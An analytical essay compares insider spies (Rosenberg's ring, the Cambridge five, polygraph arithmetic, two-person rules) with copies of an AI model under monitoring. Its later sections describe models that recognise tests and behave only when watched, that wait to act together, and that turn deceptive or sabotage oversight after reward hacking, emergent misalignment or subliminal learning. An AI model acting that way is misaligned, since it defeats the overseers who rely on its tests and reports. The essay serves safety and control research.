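The sensitive setting finds eight of the ten spies, but the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find them, so a person who fails has only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. The strict setting clears nearly all the innocent people and gives the right answer for over 99.5% of employees, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing it lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

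Most of the difficulty comes from how rare spies are. On the sensitive setting, the test wrongly fails 16% of innocent people. If half the employees were spies, about 4,000 spies and 800 innocent people would fail, so a failure would be strong evidence of spying. With only ten spies, nearly everyone tested is innocent, so the wrongful failures far outnumber the correct ones.

The committee's base rate of 1 in 1,000 is also much higher than most of the rates above. At a rate of 1 in 200,000, about 40,000 innocent people would fail the test at its sensitive setting for each spy caught. Even at the Los Alamos rate, about 125 would fail for each spy caught.

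The committee reviewed 57 studies of the polygraph's accuracy, none of which gave good evidence on real screening. Most involved mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about one specific event. The committee expected the polygraph to do worse on vague questions, such as whether someone had ever revealed a secret. It also worried that spies could train to beat the test. In 1985, for example, Velazquez travelled to Cuba with her friend Ana Montes, whom she had recruited, and their training there included practice polygraphs. Montes went on to spy for Cuba for 17 years, during which she became the top Cuba expert at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

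But the polygraph can be useful. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold the Russians the names of trainees he had taught, failed to pass a routine test in October 1995. This led the CIA and FBI to look into his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later. The National Research Council recommended that the test, if used at all, should prompt an investigation rather than settle one. It also thought the test might deter some people from spying, or persuade them to confess, as long as they believed it worked. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

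The same problem would arise for any imperfect test of a rare trait, including a test for misalignment in AI models. False alarms about models would lead to further study or delayed releases rather than 1,598 damaged careers, so a laboratory could be more suspicious of a model than an employer can be of its staff. But the laboratory doesn't know even roughly how common misaligned models are, so it can't tell how likely a model that fails the test is to be misaligned.

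### The engineers around Julius Rosenberg

The evidence so far suggests that disloyal employees are few and mostly unconnected. The ring of engineers that Julius Rosenberg ran in the 1940s is one of the best counterexamples. *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005) follows two of its members, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, from American radar laboratories to leading positions in Soviet electronics.

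The members of the ring had much in common before they began spying. Rosenberg and Barr joined the Young Communist League in 1936. Rosenberg headed a chapter at college and recruited his first sources from fellow engineers who worked for the US military or its contractors. Barr later recruited his friend Sarant, the only known member who was neither Jewish nor a graduate of City College of New York. Early on, their material went to Moscow through a single Soviet operative, Jacob Golos, whom the FBI had already identified and briefly watched.

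Barr and Sarant had fairly junior jobs, but these gave them broader knowledge than senior scientists, who usually knew the details of only a few projects. They worked out how to mass-produce weapons at Western Electric, a big military contractor, so they had to understand every component and how the components fitted together. People in Barr's department could go anywhere in the plant. According to the memoirs of Alexander Feklisov, one of their Soviet handlers, the two men copied more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes in a makeshift studio in Greenwich Village. Feklisov had some reason to exaggerate his success, but a decoded Soviet cable confirms that Sarant handed over 17 drawings of a single radar.

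It is less clear how much they helped one another get these jobs. Barr joined the Army's Signal Corps laboratories in July 1940 and Rosenberg followed two months later, but Usdin doesn't claim that Barr got him the job. The clearest case came in 1946, when Barr applied to work on missile defence at Sperry Gyroscope and named Rosenberg, his fellow spy, as one of his three personal references. When the FBI checked Barr's background the next year, its agents interviewed the other two references but inexplicably not Rosenberg, although the bureau already had an extensive file on him.

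Investigators could have followed this connection and many others. In 1941 the FBI found that Barr's former roommate, another Signal Corps engineer, was a communist. The roommate lost his job, but nobody asked about his friends. The Signal Corps dismissed Barr as a communist in February 1942. Less than a month later he was building secret radar at Western Electric, which hadn't called the Signal Corps to ask why he left. In March 1944 the FBI obtained Communist Party membership records that listed Rosenberg, Barr and Sarant, with their addresses. The Army took another 11 months to dismiss Rosenberg, and in the meantime he gave Feklisov a working proximity fuse, then a new technology, as a Christmas present. Usdin blames a lack of imagination, since the FBI and the Army thought of communists as possible troublemakers rather than as Soviet agents.

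The ring collapsed as investigators followed its members' personal connections. The trail from Klaus Fuchs led to David Greenglass, and through him to his brother-in-law, Rosenberg. Greenglass told the FBI in July 1950 that Barr had also belonged to the ring. Agents questioned Sarant that month, partly because they had learned he was Barr's friend and partly because of a newly decoded cable.

But an arrest also warns the rest of the group. The day after American newspapers reported that the FBI had arrested Greenglass, the Soviets moved Barr from Paris to Prague. The FBI's man in Paris reached Barr's last address a month late. Sarant denied everything for a week, then slipped past the agents watching him and crossed into Mexico. He and Barr later designed computers for the Soviet military. Morton Sobell, who had stood trial with the Rosenbergs, did not admit until 2008 that he had been a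 Soviet spy, according to History News Network's *John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr Say Rosenberg May Have Enlisted Two Spies*.

### The Cambridge spies

Five men who had known one another or moved in the same circles at Cambridge University spied for the Soviet Union from inside the British government. Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess and John Cairncross were students there in the 1930s, and Anthony Blunt was a young art historian at Trinity College. Communism appealed to many Cambridge students at the time, with mass unemployment at home and fascism spreading abroad.

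They also shared a recruiter. Arnold Deutsch, an Austrian working secretly for Soviet intelligence in London, recruited Philby in 1934 and asked him to name friends who might be suitable. Philby suggested Maclean and Burgess. Burgess brought in Blunt, and Blunt picked out Cairncross. Deutsch wanted young men with long careers ahead of them, and he told them to drop their communist friends and get jobs close to the centre of power.

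Most of the Cambridge spies could get government posts without one another's help, since a Cambridge degree and the right acquaintances helped a great deal. Maclean entered the Foreign Office in 1935. Cairncross was already there when the Soviets recruited him. But Burgess, who was working for a branch of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, helped Philby join it in 1940. The check on Philby's background consisted of little more than a senior officer saying he knew the family. Blunt spent the war in MI5, the service responsible for catching spies.

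By 1944 Philby was running the MI6 section that worked against the Soviet Union. The next year Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet official in Istanbul, offered to identify Soviet agents in London, including one who was very probably Philby. MI6 gave Philby the case. He warned Moscow and delayed his journey to Istanbul, and Soviet officers took Volkov away before he could talk. A second reviewer gives no protection if they are on the same side as the suspect. The same problem arises when copies of an AI model check one another, and this case is perhaps the clearest human example of it.

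Decoded Soviet cables led investigators to Maclean in 1951. Philby, then the MI6 representative in Washington, knew they were closing in. Burgess, who had been lodging in Philby's house, returned to London, and he and Maclean fled to the Soviet Union that May. Maclean was supposed to go alone. Burgess's flight drew suspicion onto Philby, who had to leave MI6. Papers in Burgess's flat pointed to Cairncross, who resigned from the civil service.

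The exposures then slowed down. MI5 couldn't prove its case against Philby, and the Foreign Secretary cleared him in Parliament in 1955. Philby escaped to Moscow in 1963, after an old acquaintance reported that he had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. Blunt confessed in 1964, after Michael Straight, an American he had recruited at Cambridge, told the FBI about him. This was 13 years after the disappearance of Burgess, one of Blunt's closest friends.

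### How far the connections reached

These two groups show that one person's disloyalty isn't always independent of another's. Someone who learned in 1945 that Rosenberg was a spy should have become much more suspicious of Barr. The same goes for Burgess and Philby.

Groups like these are a minority, though not a tiny one. Of the 207 people in PERSEREC's data for whom it is known how they began, friends and relatives recruited 30, or about one in seven. This figure probably understates the importance of social ties, because a foreign intelligence service may also find a recruit through someone who already works for it. Of the 62 people who had no clearance when they began, 21 were accomplices of somebody who had access, such as a husband or a friend.

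Living through the same period can affect even people who never meet. In PERSEREC's data, about two people a year began spying between 1947 and 1979, more than seven a year in the 1980s, and a little under three a year from 1990. Many of those who began in the 1980s were young enlisted men who wanted money and offered secrets to the Soviets on their own initiative, usually without success. Part of the rise may reflect more active investigators, since the authorities stopped 39% of the people who began in that decade before they could pass anything on. Even if the whole rise was real, it amounted to about five more spies a year in a workforce of millions.

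Personal ties between spies can give investigators leads. When Montes pleaded guilty and began to cooperate with the FBI in 2002, she told it about Velazquez, who had introduced her to Cuban intelligence. Three months later, Velazquez resigned and moved to Sweden, out of reach of extradition. Following those ties fails when a foreign service keeps its agents apart. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn also spied for Cuba in Washington and had received the same model of shortwave radio as Montes. Kendall had taught at the graduate school where Montes and Velazquez studied. The FBI didn't start looking for a spy at the State Department until 2006, and it arrested the couple in 2009.

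Disloyalty also spreads only fairly short distances through social ties. More than 100 of Barr's colleagues signed petitions asking the Army to take him back, and many crossed out their names or tore up the petitions when they heard that he was a communist. There is no sign that working with Barr, or liking him enough to defend him, made them spies. An investigator who checked Barr's classmates, roommates, referees and party contacts would have had a good chance of finding the rest of the ring without investigating most of the laboratory. Friendship and shared history can't narrow the search in this way among copies of one AI model, because a disposition that came from training is in every copy.

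## A thousand people and a thousand copies: the arithmetic compared

A laboratory's risk depends heavily on whether its workers turn out to be untrustworthy one at a time or all together. Suppose it uses 1,000 workers, each with a 0.1% chance of being untrustworthy (p = 0.001). This illustrative figure is a bit lower than the rate of known spies among the technical staff of Los Alamos (1 in 625) and much higher than the rate among Americans with clearances. The example uses the same p for people and for copies of an AI model, so the only difference is how far the workers' failures are connected.

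### One untrustworthy worker or a thousand

If the workers are people whose loyalties are unrelated, the expected number of untrustworthy ones is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The chance that all 1,000 are trustworthy is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one untrustworthy worker is about 63%. The chance that most of them are untrustworthy is so small that, written as a decimal, it would start with about 1,200 zeros.

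If the workers are copies of one model and are either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy, p is the chance that the laboratory has picked an untrustworthy model. There is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 workers are untrustworthy and a 99.9% chance that none are, so the expected number of untrustworthy workers is still 1.

So to judge the danger, it is more useful to know how many untrustworthy workers a particular harm would take, and how likely the laboratory is to have at least that many, than to know the expected number.

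| Untrustworthy workers needed | Chance with 1,000 independent people | Chance with 1,000 copies that stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 501 | practically nil | 0.1% |

For something one worker can do alone, such as stealing a secret, 1,000 copies are over 600 times less likely than 1,000 people to include anyone who would do it. This is because a laboratory that hires 1,000 people has 1,000 chances to hire another Klaus Fuchs, while one that runs 1,000 copies has only one chance to pick a bad model.

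The advantage disappears once a harm takes six or more workers, because independent people almost never fail in such numbers by coincidence. Such harms might include faking a result that several colleagues would check, or disabling monitoring that many people maintain. The table also leaves out how bad the harm would be. A thousand untrustworthy copies could do far more damage than one or two spies, so a lower chance of trouble isn't necessarily a lower risk.

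### How much one worker's failure says about another's

Real workers usually fall somewhere between these two extremes. The correlation, written ρ, measures how far the untrustworthiness of one worker predicts that of another. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. If two workers each have a chance p of being untrustworthy, the chance that both are is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both workers would have the trait if they were independent. The rest is the extra chance that comes from whatever connects them. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For a yes/no trait, the Pearson correlation is the amount by which the chance of both having it exceeds p², divided by the trait's variance, p(1 − p). Multiplying by p(1 − p) and adding p² gives the formula.

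Now let one worker write some code and another review it. Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the reviewer is untrustworthy if the author is:

p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both are untrustworthy | Chance that the reviewer is untrustworthy if the author is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
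| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

When p is this small, the chance in the last column almost equals ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the reviewer about 100 times more likely to be untrustworthy in the cases where the review matters.

Using a single ρ for every pair of people is a simplification. Joel Barr's disloyalty was strong evidence about his friend Julius Rosenberg but almost none about the engineer at the next desk. A single ρ describes copies of one model better, because any two copies have the same weights.

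### The two-person rule

Organisations that handle very dangerous things often follow a two-person rule, which requires two people to act or approve together. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies the rule to nuclear weapons so that one person alone can't carry out an unauthorised procedure. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

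Both people on a two-person team must have passed a reliability check, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. They must also stop it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) likewise requires that both people can recognise an unauthorised procedure in the task. The Air Force doesn't let two people with only interim certification form a team, so at least one member has always completed the full process.

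For independent people, the rule is extremely effective. A given worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being untrustworthy, so the chance that both members of a given pair are untrustworthy is 1 in a million. If the laboratory randomly divides its 1,000 people into 500 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair has two untrustworthy members is about 0.05%. Without the rule, the chance that somebody could do harm alone was 63%.

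If the copies are either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy, the rule doesn't reduce the risk. The chance that both copies in a pair are untrustworthy is 0.1%, the same as for a single copy, and adding more copies wouldn't lower it.

The figure for people assumes that they don't choose their partners. If untrustworthy workers could find one another and arrange to work together, any two of them in the laboratory would be enough, and the chance of there being at least two is 26%. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass couldn't have done this at Los Alamos, since none of them knew about the other two. Copies of a bad model wouldn't need to find one another, because any copy they were paired with would also be bad.

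The two-person rule can also fail with human staff when the same cause acts on both people. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault took two managers, so the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. Both managers may have been loyal until that evening, and a background check couldn't have helped.

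Their other example is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984 by two of her Sikh bodyguards, one of them a long-standing favourite of hers. That June she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two armed guards who shared a grievance and could talk to each other were enough to kill her, even though the correlation among Sikhs in government service was far below 1. The great majority of them harmed nobody.

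Such conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. If insiders were independent and as rare as in the example, there would be almost none. But the 10% isn't an estimate of ρ, because conspirators often recruit one another for a particular crime, and the database contains only crimes. It still suggests that security managers are too relaxed about the problem. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

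Adding people can help as well as hurt. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies to Scott Sagan's point that a bigger guard force is more likely to include someone working with terrorists. Bunn says that a bigger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia uses three people to guard nuclear weapons. He also argues that one turncoat among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, while one among 20 shouldn't make much difference. This is right as long as the number of turncoats stays near one as the force grows, but if the guards were 20 copies of one AI monitor with a bad disposition, all 20 would be turncoats.

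### Reviewers from another company

A laboratory can try to lower ρ by having a different company's model do the review. Nobody has measured how strongly disloyalty is correlated between models, but researchers have measured the correlation between their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better, using 400 pairs that already had a trusted verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56.

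Putting those numbers into the reviewer formula gives 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 0.6. When one of these models is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their mistakes were unrelated. That is about seven times as often, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured directly.

Using models from different companies made little difference. Among the study's six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07. A smaller model may therefore be a more independent reviewer, but it is also a worse one, since the small models were right only 66% of the time. A reviewer that can't recognise a bad act wouldn't meet the Air Force's standard.

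Two models can both get a hard question wrong without sharing any disposition to be disloyal. Disloyalty might be less correlated than mistakes if it came from an accident in one company's training, or more correlated if the companies all used the same flawed method. If the correlation for disloyalty were also 0.56, a reviewer from another company would be untrustworthy in about 56% of the cases where the author was. That is lower than the 100% for a copy of the same model, but far higher than the 0.1% for an unrelated person.

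### What a clean record proves

Suppose the laboratory has watched its 1,000 workers closely and none has done anything wrong. For independent people, this sets a limit on how common untrustworthy workers can be in the population it hires from. If the true rate were π, the chance of finding none among n people would be (1 − π)ⁿ. The usual practice is to find the rate at which this chance is only 5% and treat anything higher as ruled out. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out for medical trials, the resulting limit is:

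π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 people, the limit is 0.3%. So even a perfect record among 1,000 staff can't show that the rate is as low as the 0.1% in the example, which would take a perfect record among about 3,000.

The rule is common in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in their trials had. The limit is higher than a best guess would be, so it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

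The rule also assumes that the observers would have noticed any cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating "zero events detected" as proof of safety without asking how thorough the detection was. The same caution applies to spies, who are much harder to detect than a rash. If a security department catches only one untrustworthy worker in ten, a clean record among 1,000 people supports a limit of 3%, not 0.3%.

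For copies, there is a further problem. Statisticians have long known that measuring people who resemble one another gives less information than the headcount suggests. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the extreme case, in which all the patients at one medical practice are identical and there is no point in measuring more than one. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give as much information as the n correlated ones:

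n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator of this fraction is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an average. It grows quickly in large groups. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates a design effect of about 11 for 1,000 observations with a correlation of only 0.01, so those observations provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones.

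| Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample size of 1,000 workers | Highest rate a clean record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

The limits in the middle rows are rough, because the effective sample size was designed for averages, not counts of zero. The last row is exact, because a thousand fully correlated copies count as one case. We can learn almost nothing from one good case about how common bad ones are.

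Extra workers eventually add almost nothing, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on nine AI judges from seven model families, using 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

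Some of that correlation could have come from questions that were hard for everybody. To account for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

All this concerns how common bad models are, but a laboratory mostly wants to know whether the model it is about to use is bad. An effective sample size of 1 helps with that, because whatever the laboratory learns about one copy's disposition is true of the other 999.

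### Testing one model without a base rate

The 0.1% figure was based on human spies. Nobody has a base rate for models, so a laboratory has to start from a guess and see how far testing can improve on it.

Suppose a laboratory guesses that its new model has a 10% chance of having a bad disposition. Each test run has a 1% chance of exposing a bad model and never flags a sound one. The laboratory does 300 runs and sees nothing wrong.

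In a group of 1,000 such models, 100 of them bad and 900 sound, each bad model has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of getting through all 300 runs. About five bad models would therefore look clean, along with all 900 sound ones. The chance that a model that looks clean is bad is then about 5 in 905, or 0.5%.

| Clean test runs | Chance that the model is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
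| 300 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.07% |

The general formula, with c for the starting chance, d for the chance that one run exposes a bad model and n for the number of clean runs, is:

c(1 − d)ⁿ / (c(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − c)

The 10% was only a guess, and a different guess gives a different answer. 300 clean runs bring the chance that the model is bad from 1% down to 0.05%, or from 50% down to 4.7%. But in each case the runs divide the odds that the model is bad by about 20, so people can agree on that factor even if they disagree about the starting point.

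Testing copies takes much less work than testing people. To get the same assurance about each of 1,000 independent employees, the laboratory would need 300,000 tests, and the employees would remember them and warn one another. A fresh copy doesn't remember earlier tests unless somebody gives it a record of them.

The idea predates today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. In a passage quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggests that copies could undergo exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations to find out where their loyalties lie. He also suggests that the copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted apart. Language model sessions already end after a limited time, though notes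 left for the next session could carry some of the drift forward.

The calculation fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a bad model always recognises the tests and behaves well in them, which is a real possibility because recent models can spot some tests. Then all 100 bad models pass all 300 runs, and the chance that a model with a clean record is bad is 100 in 1,000. That is the same 10% as before the tests, and another 300,000 runs would not change it.

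Partial recognition can work in two ways. A bad model might recognise nine tests out of ten. Each run would then have a 0.1% chance of exposing it instead of 1%, and 300 clean runs would reduce the chance that it is bad only to 7.6%. Doing 3,000 runs would bring that back down to about 0.5%. Alternatively, half of all bad models might recognise every test while the rest recognise none. Then 300 clean runs would leave a 5.5% chance that the model is bad, and no amount of testing could push it below 5.3%. A laboratory that sees only clean runs can't tell which case it is in.

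Tests also can't reveal a disposition if they never include the situation that triggers it. The 1% is therefore the most optimistic number in the example, and a laboratory should probably spend more effort making its tests varied and realistic than running more of them.

### Sharing a disposition and acting on it

Copies with the same disposition can act differently. They read different text, and models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two runs on identical text can differ. In the example so far, an untrustworthy worker is one who would do harm if needed. More realistically, a copy of a bad model does harm in some small share of its tasks.

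Suppose a bad model does something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and 1,000 copies of it do one task each per day. On a given day, about ten copies will do something harmful and the other 990 will look fine. The correlation between two copies' dispositions is 1, but the correlation between their actions is about 0.01. A manager who looked only at conduct might conclude that the laboratory had ten bad workers and 990 good ones, and replace the ten with new copies. This would achieve nothing, because the new copies would be just as likely to misbehave the next day.

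The difference between disposition and action also restores some of the value of the two-person rule. If a reviewing copy of the bad model lets a harmful act through only 1% of the time, and does so at random, the author and the reviewer both fail in 1 task in 10,000. Review stops 99% of the harm, even though both copies have the same bad disposition. But 1,000 copies each doing one task a day complete 100,000 tasks in 100 days, so about ten harmful acts would still pass review.

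That calculation probably overestimates how effective the reviewer is. The reviewer reads the author's work, so it may also see whatever in the task led the author to misbehave. In the worst case, the same text brings out the bad behaviour in both copies, and the review doesn't prevent any of it.

A bad model running as 1,000 copies is, however, much easier to detect than one human spy. Suppose monitoring detects one harmful act in ten. A human spy who does something harmful on 1% of days has a 0.1% chance of being caught on any given day, and would last 1,000 days on average, or nearly three years. If 1,000 copies of a bad model each behave the same way, the chance of catching at least one is 63% on the first day, by the same arithmetic as at the start, and over 99.9% within a week.

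In either case, about ten harmful acts will have occurred on average by the time the laboratory first detects one. If it catches one of several independent spies, it learns hardly anything about the others. But if it catches one copy of a model and finds that the cause is in the weights, rather than in text that only that copy had read, it knows that all 1,000 copies share the problem and can withdraw them the same afternoon.

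This depends on the copies misbehaving at different times. A model disposed to wait until it had more access, or until many copies could act at once, would produce no early incidents to detect. The laboratory would see a long clean record and might not detect any misbehavior until all the copies were already acting.

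## Training experiments: how one trait reaches every copy

A foreign intelligence service has to recruit its spies one by one. Any of the Cambridge spies could have refused or gone to the police. In Herbig's data, foreign services recruited fewer than one American a year on average.

In training, a program shows an AI model examples or scores its answers, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the preferred output more likely. Because copies share their weights, changing 30,000 of them takes no more training than changing one. A laboratory can limit how many copies a change reaches by keeping several versions of the model, since a change to one version affects only the copies that use it.

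Most experiments on this use fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The results suggest that the effects of this training can spread beyond the task in the examples and, under some conditions, to other models.

### A flaw that spreads to other tasks

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers found this by accident and called it emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues note in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that matched control data did not have the same effect.

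Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field at a time. They tested each resulting model on 44 prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

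Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field tested, while fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. One model was fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, it gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and subtle errors are also the ones a laboratory is most likely to miss in its training data.

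The effect also appears when the model has no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training process scores them. When they rewarded bad advice, the model became misaligned in other areas too. They think general misalignment may be easy to bring out because the model already represents it.

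More realistic training had milder effects. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. For a laboratory using the model as a researcher, this is arguably more worrying than advice to rob a bank, which any reader would notice.

Researchers disagree on the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", became stronger in the misaligned models. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. On this view, bad training pushes the model towards a type of character it had already learned from its training text.

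Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model doesn't switch characters. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how closely the original model's internal representation of the prompt resembled its representation of the fine-tuning examples. The less a prompt resembled the examples, the less harmful the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to be evil. Presenting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as a programming exercise, weakened the effect of fine-tuning by 52.5% on average.

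If they are right, copies with identical weights could behave quite differently depending on how closely their work resembles the flawed training. A laboratory that sees trouble only among the copies writing code shouldn't conclude that the copies reviewing experiments are sound. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise find that the misalignment is broad but varies from one question to another.

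This misalignment can also be hard to detect. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, because it mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tracks eight behaviours separately and reports that a low overall misalignment rate can hide large changes in some of them.

### Traits in data that never mention them

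Developers often build a cheaper model (the student) by training it to imitate the output of a better one (the teacher). Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher some trait, such as a favourite animal or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often acquired the trait anyway, an effect they called subliminal learning.

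Outsiders can't exactly repeat the main subliminal learning experiments, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the models used. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore used three smaller open-weight models. They trained each student model on 10,000 lists of numbers from a model with the trait, and trained a control student on lists from the same model without it.

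The effect was inconsistent. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than numbers did. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect with either. These tests covered preferences for animals, actors and politicians, so they don't show how reliably a teacher would pass on misalignment in the same way.

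*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of why the teacher and student need to start from the same weights. The trait slightly distorts the numbers the teacher produces, and the student learns to reproduce the distortion. The adjustments that reproduce it also bring the trait, but only if the student's internal structure is nearly the same as the teacher's. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so they contain no message that a different model could read. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction removed nearly all of the effect.

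The strongest doubts concern the fine-tuning method. Most of the open-weight experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. The effect also depended on the standard instruction at the start of each conversation. Before subliminal training, one model named the wolf as its favourite animal 9% of the time. Afterwards, it did so up to 50% of the time with the instruction used in training, but at most 20% of the time with a different one.

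So accidental transfer of this kind may be unlikely in ordinary large-scale training. But Nief and colleagues couldn't study the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

It is also unclear whether a laboratory could find such a trait by inspecting the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, and it did barely better than chance. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instructions from such data, even where the student had hardly changed. A laboratory could use this method to check data for such traits before training on them.

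A student may also inherit only part of a trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. In tests with owls and the colour crimson, this happened whether the teacher loved or hated them. However, students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite animal 9% of the time, while students of owl-hating teachers never did. A successor could therefore inherit something related to its predecessor's disposition but not the disposition itself.

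### Why a new model is not a fresh hire

Traits can also pass visibly from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The scoring system used to train this personality had given higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

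The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins grew at nearly the same relative rate in training answers without the Nerdy personality as in those with it. OpenAI explains that reusing a model's answers as training examples can strengthen such a habit further. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

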